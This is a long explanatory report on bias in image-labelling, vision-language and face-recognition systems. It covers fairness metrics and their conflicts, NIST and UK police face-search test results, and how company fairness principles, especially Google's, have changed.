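Barlas and colleagues tested whether the scene changes the gender label. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (2020), Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues instead tested whether a person's gender changes the other labels. They used official portraits of members of the 115th US Congress, who all have the same job, wear business clothes and look at the camera, mostly in front of a plain background. They also collected 198,170 images that the members had tweeted between January 2017 and June 2018. At least three crowd workers checked each image in a sample of 9,250 of these tweeted images.

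They mainly tested Cloud Vision, which at the time could still detect people and distinguish men from women. The label counts in the table are averages for the portraits, adjusted for race, age and party.

| Result | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised in portraits | 75.5% | 85.8% |
| Recognised in tweeted images | 25.8% | 45.3% |
| Labels about body and appearance | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Labels about occupation | 3.0 | 4.7 |

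Cloud Vision rarely reported a person who wasn't there. Its mistakes were mostly omissions, and it left out women more often than men.

Crowd workers generally agreed with the labels Cloud Vision returned. "Hairstyle" was a reasonable label for almost any of the portraits, since 98% of the women and 97% of the men had some visible hair. Yet Cloud Vision returned it for more than half of the women and hardly any of the men. The only occupation it gave to women more often than to men was "television presenter", while men more often got "white collar worker", "spokesperson" and "military officer". It labelled Congresswoman Lucille Roybal-Allard a "television presenter" with "black hair", and Senator Steve Daines an "official" and "businessperson".

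Labels can be accurate and still biased because a service returns only a few of the many that would be true. Imagine a portrait of a woman and one of a man, each with ten true labels, including "hair", "smile", "suit" and "official". The service returns the five with the highest scores. If captions in the training data mention women's hair more often than men's, "hair" may make the top five for her and miss it for him, while "official" does the opposite. All ten returned labels are correct, so an accuracy check finds nothing wrong. Schwemmer and colleagues instead ask whether a label appears equally often for both groups when the thing it describes is in the picture:

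P("hair" returned | visible hair, woman) = P("hair" returned | visible hair, man)

Someone has to determine what is in each picture for this test, which is harder for some labels than others. Cloud Vision returned "smile" for over 90% of the women and under 25% of the men. One of the researchers counted smiles on 91% of the women and 86% of the men, but found so many borderline expressions that the team advises against using the label at all.

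The bias could also mislead anyone who used the labels for research. Cloud Vision applied the label "girl" to about 5% of the images that congresswomen tweeted, compared with 1.5% of those from congressmen. Because it also labelled the congresswomen themselves "girl", the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the women posted more pictures of children.

Amazon's and Microsoft's services showed similar patterns when labeling the portraits. Amazon's returned "attorney" and "executive" for men, and "teen", "girl" and "kid" for women, although everyone in the portraits was at least 34. Microsoft's returned "cake" and "kitchen" for portraits of women that contained neither.

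The services have changed since then, but *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found a similar division in Clarifai's labels. Clarifai gave women more labels about looks and men more labels about education. It returned "sexy" only for people it had classified as female.

### Whether the effects have shrunk in vision-language models

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured how closely models' gender bias follows their training data. They used software to estimate the gender of almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. For each of 2,261 words for occupations and social roles, they calculated how often pictures with that word in their captions showed women. They also measured how strongly CLIP models trained on the collection associated the same words with women or men.

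A linear formula based on these shares explained 57% to 71% of the variation in one CLIP model's gender bias, depending on the test photographs. It explained about 64% for Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data. This is good evidence that models learn from what appears together, though the researchers didn't change the data and retrain the models to confirm it. The remaining variation may come from indirect links between words or from amplification. The collection also contains damaging associations with ethnicity. People whom the software classified as Middle Eastern were about three times as common among pictures with crime-related captions as in the collection overall. The researchers couldn't determine how much the models pick up such associations, because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

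In ordinary captions, the gap between how often models get men's and women's gender wrong has become very small. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026), six open models described COCO pictures that each showed one person, and their error rates for men and women differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. However, captions that avoided gendered words counted as correct, so the small gap may partly reflect cautious wording.

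Some of the same models had much larger gaps when they had to choose "his" or "her" for someone at work. For pictures of two people, MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate was 45 points higher for women than for men, while Phi-3.5's was 36 points higher for men. The two newest models, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, had gaps of under 5 points. A few examples in the prompt could reverse the bias. For pictures of one person, MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate was 28 points higher for women, but after the model received eight examples that all showed women, it was 27 points higher for men.

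In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four open models on generated pictures of workers whose gender was not visible, where spurious clues should matter most. The pictures covered 15 occupations. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost always gave gender-neutral descriptions. When forced to guess the person's gender, all four usually answered "male". They did so 88% to 97% of the time for hairdressers, although 92% of US hairdressers are women.

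A model that relied only on the link between hairdressing and women would have answered "female". The researchers found associations with women for some of these occupations inside the models, but these weakened in the later layers. The models seem to have a general bias toward answering "male" that can override what they have learned about an occupation. Only one person checked the pictures for visible signs of gender, so some of the faceless figures may also have looked slightly male.

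Image generators often exaggerate gender stereotypes about occupations. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared the gender balance of the people they draw in different occupations with labour statistics. The worst model, Gen-4, exaggerated the gender imbalance in US occupations by about 44%. This figure isn't comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues because it measures amplification relative to the labour market, not the training data.

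Direct questions work less well for testing commercial models, which often refuse to answer them. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) report that on four older bias tests, GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of the prompts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%. They instead attached a photograph presented as a picture of the user, asked for a story about an imaginary person, and compared the characters' jobs and other traits between male and female users. The table gives the gender bias scores of older models and their successors, where 0 means no difference and 100 means the largest possible difference.

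| Models | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 26.3 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.3 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.8 | 27.3 |
| InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B | 40.3 | 41.2 |
| InternVL3-14B and InternVL3.5-14B | 37.6 | 48.0 |
| InternVL3-38B and InternVL3.5-38B | 41.7 | 28.4 |

Bias fell in three of the six pairs and rose in the other three. The commercial models had lower scores than most of the open ones, but none was close to zero. Even an unbiased model would probably score somewhat above zero, since the stories for each group would differ by chance. The companies have since released newer models.

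How biased a model appears can depend almost entirely on the test. InternVL3.5-8B made equally few gender errors about men and women in its COCO captions, but it had one of the higher bias scores for stories. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked models whether a photograph showed a man or a woman in a particular occupation, and reported the largest overall gender effect for the same model.

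Tests that name an occupation or trait in advance also miss associations that nobody thought to look for. *SPELUNKA* (2026) searches for these automatically and found that one model linked "smiling" with "good person". It compared 15 associations across two collections of face photographs, and 14 pointed in the same direction in both. If services learn the link between smiling and being a good person, the unequal "smile" labels in the Congress portraits could affect more than how they describe a face.

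## Measuring whether a vision system is fair

Researchers define fairness in several ways, so a vision system can pass one fairness test and fail another on the same photographs. In most real conditions, a system can't satisfy all of these definitions at once.

### Four definitions and an example

Suppose a system decides whether to return a single label, such as "knife", for a photograph. Y is 1 if the photograph contains a knife and 0 if it doesn't. Ŷ is 1 if the system returns the label and 0 if it doesn't. G is the group, A or B, that the person in the photograph belongs to.

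Demographic parity means that the system returns the label equally often for both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Equalised odds means that the error rates are equal. The system must have the same hit rate (the share of real knives it finds) and the same false positive rate for both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

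Equal precision means that a returned label is equally likely to be right for both groups:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Worst-group accuracy is a score, not a condition. It is the share of correct decisions in whichever group has the lowest share:

min over groups g of P(Ŷ = Y | G = g)

Suppose a system checks 1,000 photographs of group A and 1,000 of group B for knives. There is a knife in 100 of the group A photographs and 20 of the group B photographs. For both groups, the system finds 90% of the knives and raises a false alarm on 5% of the photographs without a knife.

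| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Knives found | 90 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| False alarms | 45 of 900 | 49 of 980 |
| Photographs given the label | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Precision | 67% | 27% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.9% |

The system satisfies equalised odds exactly. Someone without a knife has a 5% chance of a false alarm in either group. But a security guard who acts on the labels will be wrong about a third of the time with group A and almost three-quarters of the time with group B. The system also fails demographic parity, because it labels group A twice as often as group B.

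Comparing accuracy gives a different result again, with group A slightly worse off. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system recognizes rare objects, because a system that never returned "knife" would be right for 90% of group A's photographs and 98% of group B's.

### Why the definitions conflict

The conflict comes from the base rate, which is the share of a group's photographs that really contain the object. Call it b, the hit rate h and the false positive rate f. The odds that a returned label is right are

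(h / f) × b / (1 − b)

In the example, h/f is 0.90/0.05 = 18. For group A the odds are 18 × 100/900 = 2, or two right labels for each wrong one. For group B they are 18 × 20/980, or about 0.37. If h and f are the same for both groups but b differs, precision must differ too. The exceptions are a system that never raises a false alarm, whose labels are all correct, and one that never finds the object.

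The share of photographs that get the label is

f + b × (h − f)

If a vision system has the same error rates for two groups, but knives appear more often in photographs of one group, it can return "knife" for the same share of both groups' photographs only if it is as likely to do so when there is no knife as when there is one. That would make the system useless for detecting knives.

Demographic parity and equal precision can hold together, but only if the system misses most of the knives in group A's photographs. In each group, the share of photographs labelled times the precision equals h × b, the hit rate times the share of photographs that show a knife. If the share labelled and the precision are equal across groups, h × b must be equal too. Knives are five times as common in group A's photographs, so its hit rate would have to be a fifth of group B's, and therefore at most 20%.

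In the example, improving the system on one fairness criterion makes it worse on another. To raise group B's precision to 67% and still find 18 knives, the system would have to cut its false alarms from 49 to 9. Group B's false positive rate would then be 0.9%, against 5% for group A. A developer could try this with a higher confidence threshold for group B, but would probably lose some of the 18 knives. To apply the label 67 times in each group, the system would have to miss at least 33 of group A's 100 knives, which is levelling down.

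The conflict disappears when base rates are equal, so a benchmark with equal base rates can hide it. If half of each group's test photographs contained a knife, the same system would have a precision of 95% for both groups. A developer who saw only that result could not tell that most of the labels for group B would be wrong in actual use.

The choice of fairness criterion depends on the label. An image either contains a knife or doesn't, so error rates and precision are both meaningful, and demographic parity would be a strange requirement if one group really did appear with knives more often. CelebA's "Attractive" label has no correct answer, so there is little to compare except how often each group receives it.

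### What a test set needs

Testers need to know who belongs to which group, and often they have to guess. Wrong group labels tend to make a gap look smaller. Suppose a system errs on 2% of group A and 10% of group B, the groups are the same size, and 20% of the people in each carry the other group's label. The measured error rates are

Labelled A: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

Labelled B: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

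Errors in the group labels can make a gap of 8 points look like one of 4.8. *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (2025) likewise concludes that more reliable group labels make estimates of fairness less biased and less variable. The 4.8 figure assumes that errors in the group labels are unrelated to the system's own errors. If the same dim photographs cause both, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

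For skin tone, testers increasingly use the Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022. It separates darker tones more finely than the Fitzpatrick scale. But annotators rating the same person often differ by one tone, so comparing tone 7 with tone 8 would mean little. With broader bands, such as 1 to 3, 4 to 7 and 8 to 10, this disagreement mostly affects people near a border, but the bands also hide differences within each one.

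A fairness test needs enough people in each subgroup to estimate the error rate reliably. If a system makes no mistakes on n people, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the conventional 95% level of confidence. With 60 people that is 5%, and it takes about 300 to rule out a rate above 1%. Ten photographs each of 60 people give a less precise estimate than one each of 600, because a system tends to get photographs of the same person all right or all wrong. Two genders, three skin-tone bands and four age groups make 24 subgroups, or 7,200 people at 300 each.

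The photographs also have to be of comparable quality. Poor exposure is one cause of unequal errors. *FRTE Demographics*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes another, which is that a camera nobody adjusts for height photographs very tall or very short people from an angle. A test on such pictures measures the photography as well as the algorithm. But if an airport or office uses the same cameras, a test on perfect portraits will miss errors that people experience there, so it makes sense to run both tests.

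Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) meets more of these requirements than most earlier collections. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues presented it in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025). It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people gave informed consent, were paid and can withdraw their images. They reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry. The benchmark also records details such as hairstyle and lighting, so it can help explain a gap between groups as well as detect it.

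Sony AI found that some of the models it tested were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, partly because their hairstyles vary more. When asked a neutral question about a person's occupation, a vision-language model sometimes answered with a stereotype such as drug dealer or sex worker. Questions about what crime a person had committed drew toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry and for people with darker skin.

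FHIBE is still small for comparing narrow subgroups. If its 1,981 people were spread evenly over 24 subgroups, each would have about 83, too few to rule out an error rate of 3%. Participants can also withdraw, so the collection can change, and scores from different years may not be exactly comparable.

### NIST's tests of face recognition

Fairness is best measured in face recognition, largely because NIST can test it on government photographs. NIST reports that its 2019 study of demographic effects used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST counts false matches, which link photographs of two different people, and false non-matches, which fail to link two photographs of the same person.

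NIST applies one threshold to everyone because a system usually cannot adjust itself to whoever is in the picture, as its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains. ISO/IEC 19795-10, the international standard for such tests, recommends the same approach. Some researchers have instead given each group the threshold that suits it best, but *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) warns that this makes systems look fairer than they are.

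False non-matches depend heavily on image quality, while false matches occur even between excellent portraits, mainly because the two people look alike. A group has more false matches when an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from that group. NIST says this can happen when the group is under-represented in the training data. That fits the scarcity explanation but doesn't show how much of the gap scarcity accounts for.

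For algorithms that compare two photographs, NIST sets the threshold so that, overall, 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match. It pairs people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and calculates a false match rate for each of 50 groups (five regions, five age groups and two sexes). Random pairs would make the task look easier, since few algorithms would confuse a young Polish man with an elderly Kenyan woman.

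NIST separately tests algorithms that search for a face in a large collection. Its test collection holds 727,975 border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 people from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. NIST has no record of their ethnicity, so it uses country of birth instead, and it chose countries with little recent migration from other continents. The false positive rate in this test is the share of searches for people not in the collection that still return someone.

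The slides give false positive rates, apparently from different algorithms. In one result, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women was 19 times the Eastern European women's rate. In a third, no group's rate was more than three times the Eastern European women's rate, which suggests that very large gaps are not inevitable.

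These ratios partly depend on how many women from each group are in the collection. It has 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman has about 3.4 times as many chances to falsely match another woman from the same group. That explains only a small part of a 200-fold difference. The collection has only 10,675 West African women. If false positives rise in proportion to a group's size, the algorithm with the 19-fold gap was about 50 times as likely to confuse any two West African women as any two Eastern European women.

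Singal (2026) reported in September, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, that demographic gaps persist in NIST's latest results for algorithms that compare two photographs. Slides by NIST's Patrick Grother, with data up to 2026, show broad and lasting gains in overall accuracy and list the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. In age estimation, a form of face analysis, gaps between groups are shrinking among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

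### The UK test of a police search algorithm

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs for a match to a picture of an unknown person, such as an image from a security camera. They do so about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They have been using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, although the current version at the time was 5.9. Cognitec said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

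*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test that the Home Office commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, and published in December 2025. The testers photographed 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for them among roughly 180,000 custody photographs, with about 30,000 from each of six groups defined by ethnicity and gender. The person was in the collection in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914.

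Without a threshold, the correct person came first in 99.91% of searches for people in the collection. But a system with no threshold also returns a candidate for everyone who isn't in the collection. The table gives the percentage of searches for absent people that returned at least one wrong candidate, with the overall hit rate in the last row.

| Person searched for | Threshold 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
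|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 48.0 |
| Asian men | 0.4 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 38.6 |
| Black women | 1.2 | 9.9 | 38.5 | 71.6 |
| Black men | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 26.8 |
| White women | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
| White men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Everyone | 0.2 | 2.7 | 13.1 | 32.6 |
| Hit rate, everyone | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

At a threshold of 0.90, nobody was falsely matched, but the overall hit rate dropped to 91.9%. The drop was uneven, leaving hit rates of 97.9% for Asian people, 91.3% for White people and 86.9% for Black people.

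The Home Office says the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police used. In the test, that hit rate required a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9%. The Home Office describes the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

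A false positive mainly affects the person in the custody photograph, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the search picture. The National Physical Laboratory therefore estimated who would appear as the top wrong candidate if the people being searched for had the same demographic mix as recent arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of these candidates, compared with only about 1% of arrests in the groups tested. White men would make up 29% of the candidates, compared with 69% of arrests.

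The reliability of a match also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of people searched for who are in the collection. In 1,000 searches for Black women at a threshold of 0.80, if half of the women are in the collection, the system finds about 497 of them and returns a wrong candidate for about 50 of the rest. If only 100 are in it, the system finds about 99 and returns a wrong candidate for about 89 of the rest. The error rates are the same in both cases, but an officer should trust the candidates much less in the second.

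Real searches may be less accurate than those in the test. The volunteers' photographs were generally sharp and well posed, unlike many security-camera pictures. The police collection is also about a hundred times as large as the one tested, which creates more chances of a false match. It probably contains a much higher share of white men too, which would raise their false positive rate relative to the test. Trained staff have to check every candidate and look for other evidence, but the test did not measure how many mistakes they catch.

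The laboratory's definition of a fair system is also open to question. It counts a system as equitable if there is no difference between groups, or if the difference is not statistically significant or has no consequences for the people affected. The significance condition is easier to meet in a smaller test, and this one included only 60 Black women. At a threshold of 0.85, the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for four of the other five groups, but the laboratory judged the variation too small to assess as significant.

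By December 2025 the Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm, which it said could run "with no significant demographic variation", and it planned operational tests for early 2026. The strength of that claim depends partly on how many people the testers included. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only a week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier.

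### When fairness measures disagree

Research by the testing company Fime and academic partners found that no one measure can reliably provide the single fairness score that regulators and buyers often want for face recognition systems (Sanon, *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, October 2026). The researchers compared 19 measures under varied conditions and concluded that the right choice depends on the type of bias (Fime, *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*).

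The police figures show how such disagreement arises. The table compares false positive rates for Black and White people at three thresholds. The last column uses a measure from NIST, which divides the highest group's rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The groups here are Asian, Black and White people.

| Threshold | Black | White | Difference in points | Ratio | Highest rate / geometric mean |
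|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5.5% | 0.04% | 5.5 | 138 | 5.7 |
| 0.75 | 23.7% | 2.4% | 21.3 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 11.6% | 39.4 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

The system is fairest at 0.80 when judged by the difference, but at 0.70 when judged by either of the other two measures, where it falsely matches half of the Black people searched for. Ratios are also unstable when errors are rare. The margin of error on the 0.04% is as large as the figure itself, so the true ratio could be far from 138, and at 0.85 the ratio is undefined because the White rate is zero.

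Using a separate threshold for each group would change the result again. With thresholds of 0.80 for Black people and 0.75 for White people, the hit rates are 99.2% and 99.1%, and the false positive rates are 5.5% and 2.4%. The ratio between the false positive rates falls from 138 to 2.3, even though the algorithm is the same. However, a police officer trying to identify an unknown face could not reliably apply the two thresholds.

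Other measures combine both kinds of error in one score, which requires someone to decide how much each kind counts. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes one from NIST that multiplies the two worst-case ratios after raising each to a chosen power:

(highest false match rate / geometric mean)^α × (highest false non-match rate / geometric mean)^β

If α is 1 and β is 0, the police algorithm scores 5.7 at a threshold of 0.80, and Black people are the worst-off group. If α is 0 and β is 1, it scores about 1.5, and the worst-off group is White people, whose hit rate was 98.7%. The second gap is small and may be due to chance, which can't be determined from the score alone. The weights should depend on the use, because a false match in a murder inquiry can do far more harm than a missed match that delays someone at an office door for a minute.

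*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) also reports strong disagreement between measures, but the evidence is weak. It groups people by the first letter of their names, and its figures are inconsistent. One group has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 3%, so its accuracy must lie between 95% and 97%, yet the paper reports 90%. The four groups also rank in the same order on all three measures, despite the reported disagreement.

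ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires testers to publish both error rates for every group. According to NIST, it also requires two summary measures. One is the highest group's rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality and which is 0 when all groups have the same rate. Readers can use the full rates to calculate whichever comparison fits their use. Few image-labelling services publish anything comparable for the thousands of labels they return.

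## What company fairness principles promise, and what is legally binding

When Google removed the labels "man" and "woman" from Cloud Vision in 2020, it cited its principle on bias, the second of seven AI principles it had published in June 2018. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It wrote them after an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense to analyse drone footage. Later debate about the principles has mostly concerned weapons and surveillance, and the one on bias has had much less scrutiny.

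### The 2018 principle, clause by clause

The principle has a heading, "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias", and three sentences.

In the first sentence, Google states that algorithms and datasets "can reflect, reinforce, or reduce unfair biases". A model reflects a bias if it copies an imbalance in its training data, reinforces it if it exaggerates the imbalance, as Zhao and colleagues' model did with women cooking, and reduces it if its predictions are more even than the data. But in the heading, Google promises only to avoid creating or reinforcing bias. Read literally, a model that copies its data exactly would not break this promise, even if annotators called women "bossy" twice as often as men.

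Google acknowledges in the second sentence that telling fair from unfair bias "is not always simple, and differs across cultures and societies". A system that returns "beard" more often for men than for women is skewed, but few people would call it unfair. People disagree sharply, however, about whether software should label anyone a woman based on a photograph. Cloud Vision has one label vocabulary for customers all over the world, and the principle doesn't specify whose idea of fairness it should follow, so someone at Google has to decide.

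In the third sentence, Google promises that it "will seek to avoid unjust impacts on people". It can keep this promise even if its efforts fail. The word "impacts" is also unclear. It plainly covers a false match that leads to an arrest. It may not cover tagging a religious group's wedding clothes "costume" if nobody loses a job or a loan as a result, though Katzman and colleagues would call that a harm. Google evidently read the word broadly in 2020, since a gender label in an image-labelling service rarely causes anyone material harm.

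The sentence ends with a list of sensitive characteristics: race, ethnicity, gender, nationality, income, sexual orientation, ability, and political or religious belief. The words "particularly" and "such as" make these examples, so the principle can also cover other traits. The list omits age, and it also omits skin tone, the trait with the best-known evidence of unequal errors. It does include income and political belief, which US federal employment law does not protect.

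Bias related to some of the listed traits is very hard to test for. A company can use a collection like Dollar Street to measure how well a system works for people of different incomes. For sexual orientation or belief, it would need volunteers who disclose these traits, and few test collections include such people.

Google also left out most of what an outsider would need to check the promise. It didn't specify a metric. The knife detector in the earlier example passes if fairness means equal error rates and fails if it means equal precision, and nothing in the principle favours either. Nor did Google say how large a gap would be unacceptable. It came closest to offering a remedy in the fourth principle, where it promised "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal" without saying who would hear an appeal.

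Google's own reviewers, not an outside judge, decide whether the company should pursue an application. They apply precedents in a process Google compared to case law. They can recommend technical checks for unfair bias and consult outside advisers, such as human rights experts, if they think it necessary. A council of senior Google executives makes decisions that might affect several products.

Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500 reviews that year, over twice as many as the year before, most of them about generative AI. Reviewers looked for unfair biases and stereotypes, among other harms. But the count doesn't show how many reviews found bias or led to a change in a product.

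### The revision of February 2025

Google replaced all seven principles on 4 February 2025. *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, organises the new version around three "core tenets" (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) and does not mention bias. Google said it made the change because billions of people now use AI and because bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization have published common frameworks.

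Google's new principles mention bias briefly. Google commits to "rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" to limit harmful outcomes and "avoid unfair bias", according to the text captured by ConductAtlas, a policy archive, on 24 September 2026. The wording was essentially the same in February 2025, when three US senators quoted it in a letter to Google.

The old principle had its own heading and 59 words of text. The new version reduces it to three words at the end of a sentence about harmful outcomes in general. It drops the list of characteristics and the acknowledgment that cultures disagree about what is fair.

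The new wording is stronger in two small ways. It mentions testing and monitoring, which the old fairness principle did not, and it drops "seek to". The second improvement is slight, because Google now promises to use safeguards meant to avoid bias, but doesn't promise that they will succeed.

The list's practical effect is hard to judge because Google never tied it to any measurement. But outsiders could use it as a checklist and ask, for example, why a company that had listed income published no error rates for poor households. Under the current text, Google can still treat income-based bias as unfair, but it has not said it will.

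Critics of the revision were mostly concerned about issues other than bias. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) to vague language that could allow military uses. Most of the seven questions in the senators' letter, which Senator Markey's office (2025) published, are about weapons, surveillance and other harmful uses. Only the sixth is about bias. In it, the senators ask for a detailed account of how Google will keep the new commitment, including the testing and monitoring it intends to do.

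Google's annual reports contain little of that detail. Its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published the same month as the revision, is 17 pages long. In the one sentence that deals directly with the subject, Google says it prioritises neutral and inclusive design principles "with a goal of minimizing unfair bias". Google also says, in a case study of Gemma, its family of open models, that it ran two public tests for stereotypes, WinoBias and BBQ. WinoBias checks whether a model links pronouns to stereotypical jobs, and BBQ checks whether it falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer. Google says the results were within its internal thresholds, but gives neither the results nor the thresholds. Both tests use only text, so they don't measure how a model labels pictures. The report also lists a research paper on health equity and bias in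 language models, and reproduces Google's 2019 template for model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model. The template has fields for fairness constraints and demographic groups. Neither the listing nor the template includes test results.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) is 16 pages long and does not mention bias or fairness. It deals at length with agents, cybersecurity, child safety and the risks of more advanced AI. The closest it comes is a passage on software that screens for diabetic eye disease, where Google cites its work with Aboriginal communities in rural Australia as a sign of its "commitment to equity". That passage is about access to screening and does not compare the software's accuracy for different groups. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), the post that introduced the report, calls Google's AI principles "north star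 standards" and does not mention bias either.

Readers can't tell from Google's report on how it applies its principles whether the company kept its fairness commitment in 2025. This doesn't prove that Google has stopped testing for bias, because internal reviews may still cover it and companies publish some test results elsewhere, such as in the documentation for individual models.

### What other companies commit to

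The other large companies' headline commitments are as short as Google's current one. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* lists fairness as one of six principles and describes it in a single sentence, which says that AI systems "should treat all people fairly". A separate principle on inclusiveness refers to people's backgrounds and abilities. *Responsible AI*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, defines fairness as "considering impacts on different groups of stakeholders". Amazon's company-wide *Our approach* uses similar words and adds "broader societal issues".

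IBM lists fairness among the pillars of its AI ethics and defines it as the equitable treatment of individuals and groups. Facebook, now Meta, published five pillars of responsible AI in 2021, promising that everyone should be treated fairly and that its products should work equally well for all people. The promise of equal performance is the most testable in the group, since one audit showing unequal error rates would contradict it.

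| Company | Fairness commitment | Characteristics named in it |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Seek to avoid unjust impacts | Race, ethnicity, gender, nationality, income, sexual orientation, ability, political or religious belief |
| Google, since 2025 | Avoid unfair bias | None |
| Microsoft | Treat all people fairly | None |
| Amazon (AWS) | Consider impacts on different groups | None |
| IBM | Treat individuals and groups equitably | None |
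| Meta | Treat everyone fairly and work equally well for all | None |

AWS was slightly more specific in May 2024, when one of its pages still gave gender and ethnicity as examples of the groups it had in mind. Its advice to customers is also more detailed than its own commitments. AWS tells developers to compare accuracy, precision and recall (the hit rate) across groups, check the differences against acceptable thresholds, and test whether outputs reinforce stereotypes. This is sound advice, but it lets customers set the thresholds and doesn't commit Amazon to publishing such figures for Rekognition.

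Microsoft has gone furthest in turning a principle into a procedure. Its Responsible AI Standard (Microsoft, 2022) sets three fairness goals for product teams. The first, on quality of service, requires a team to identify the demographic groups at risk of worse service, including groups defined by a combination of traits, such as the darker-skinned women in "Gender Shades". The team must check whether its datasets include these groups and collect data to close the gaps. It must then choose metrics and record, for each one, any minimum level that every group should reach and the largest acceptable difference between groups.

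These are the metric and the threshold that Google's principle lacks, but the standard sets no numbers, so the result depends heavily on what each team picks. In 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru found that Microsoft's own gender classifier was 79.2% accurate for darker-skinned women and 100% accurate for lighter-skinned men. It would have failed if a team had required at least 95% accuracy for every group and a gap of at most 2 points, but passed if the limits had been 75% and 25 points. Teams can also choose between absolute and relative limits, which can give opposite results for the same system.

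Under Microsoft's standard, a system that misses its targets can still go on sale. The team has to reconsider the design, including the training data, though Microsoft acknowledges that it is "seldom clear" how to trade fairness against overall performance. If gaps remain, the team has to document any "justifiable factors" behind them (the standard's example is image resolution in face recognition) and tell customers which groups may get worse results. That disclosure would be useful to a buyer, but the person in the photograph is usually not the customer and may never see it.

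The second goal applies to systems that affect access to benefits like jobs, loans, housing or healthcare. Teams have to limit the difference between the rates at which groups receive these benefits. This is a form of demographic parity, which can conflict with the first goal of equal performance.

Microsoft's third goal, to minimise "stereotyping, demeaning, and erasing outputs", is the most relevant to image labels. These are three of the four types of harm that Katzman and colleagues distinguish. The standard omits the fourth, reifying, so it contains no direct objection to a classifier that sorts everyone into male and female. For this goal, teams must plan how to evaluate the risk but need not set a target level or maximum gap. Microsoft explains that methods for reducing these harms are less advanced than methods for reducing differences in service.

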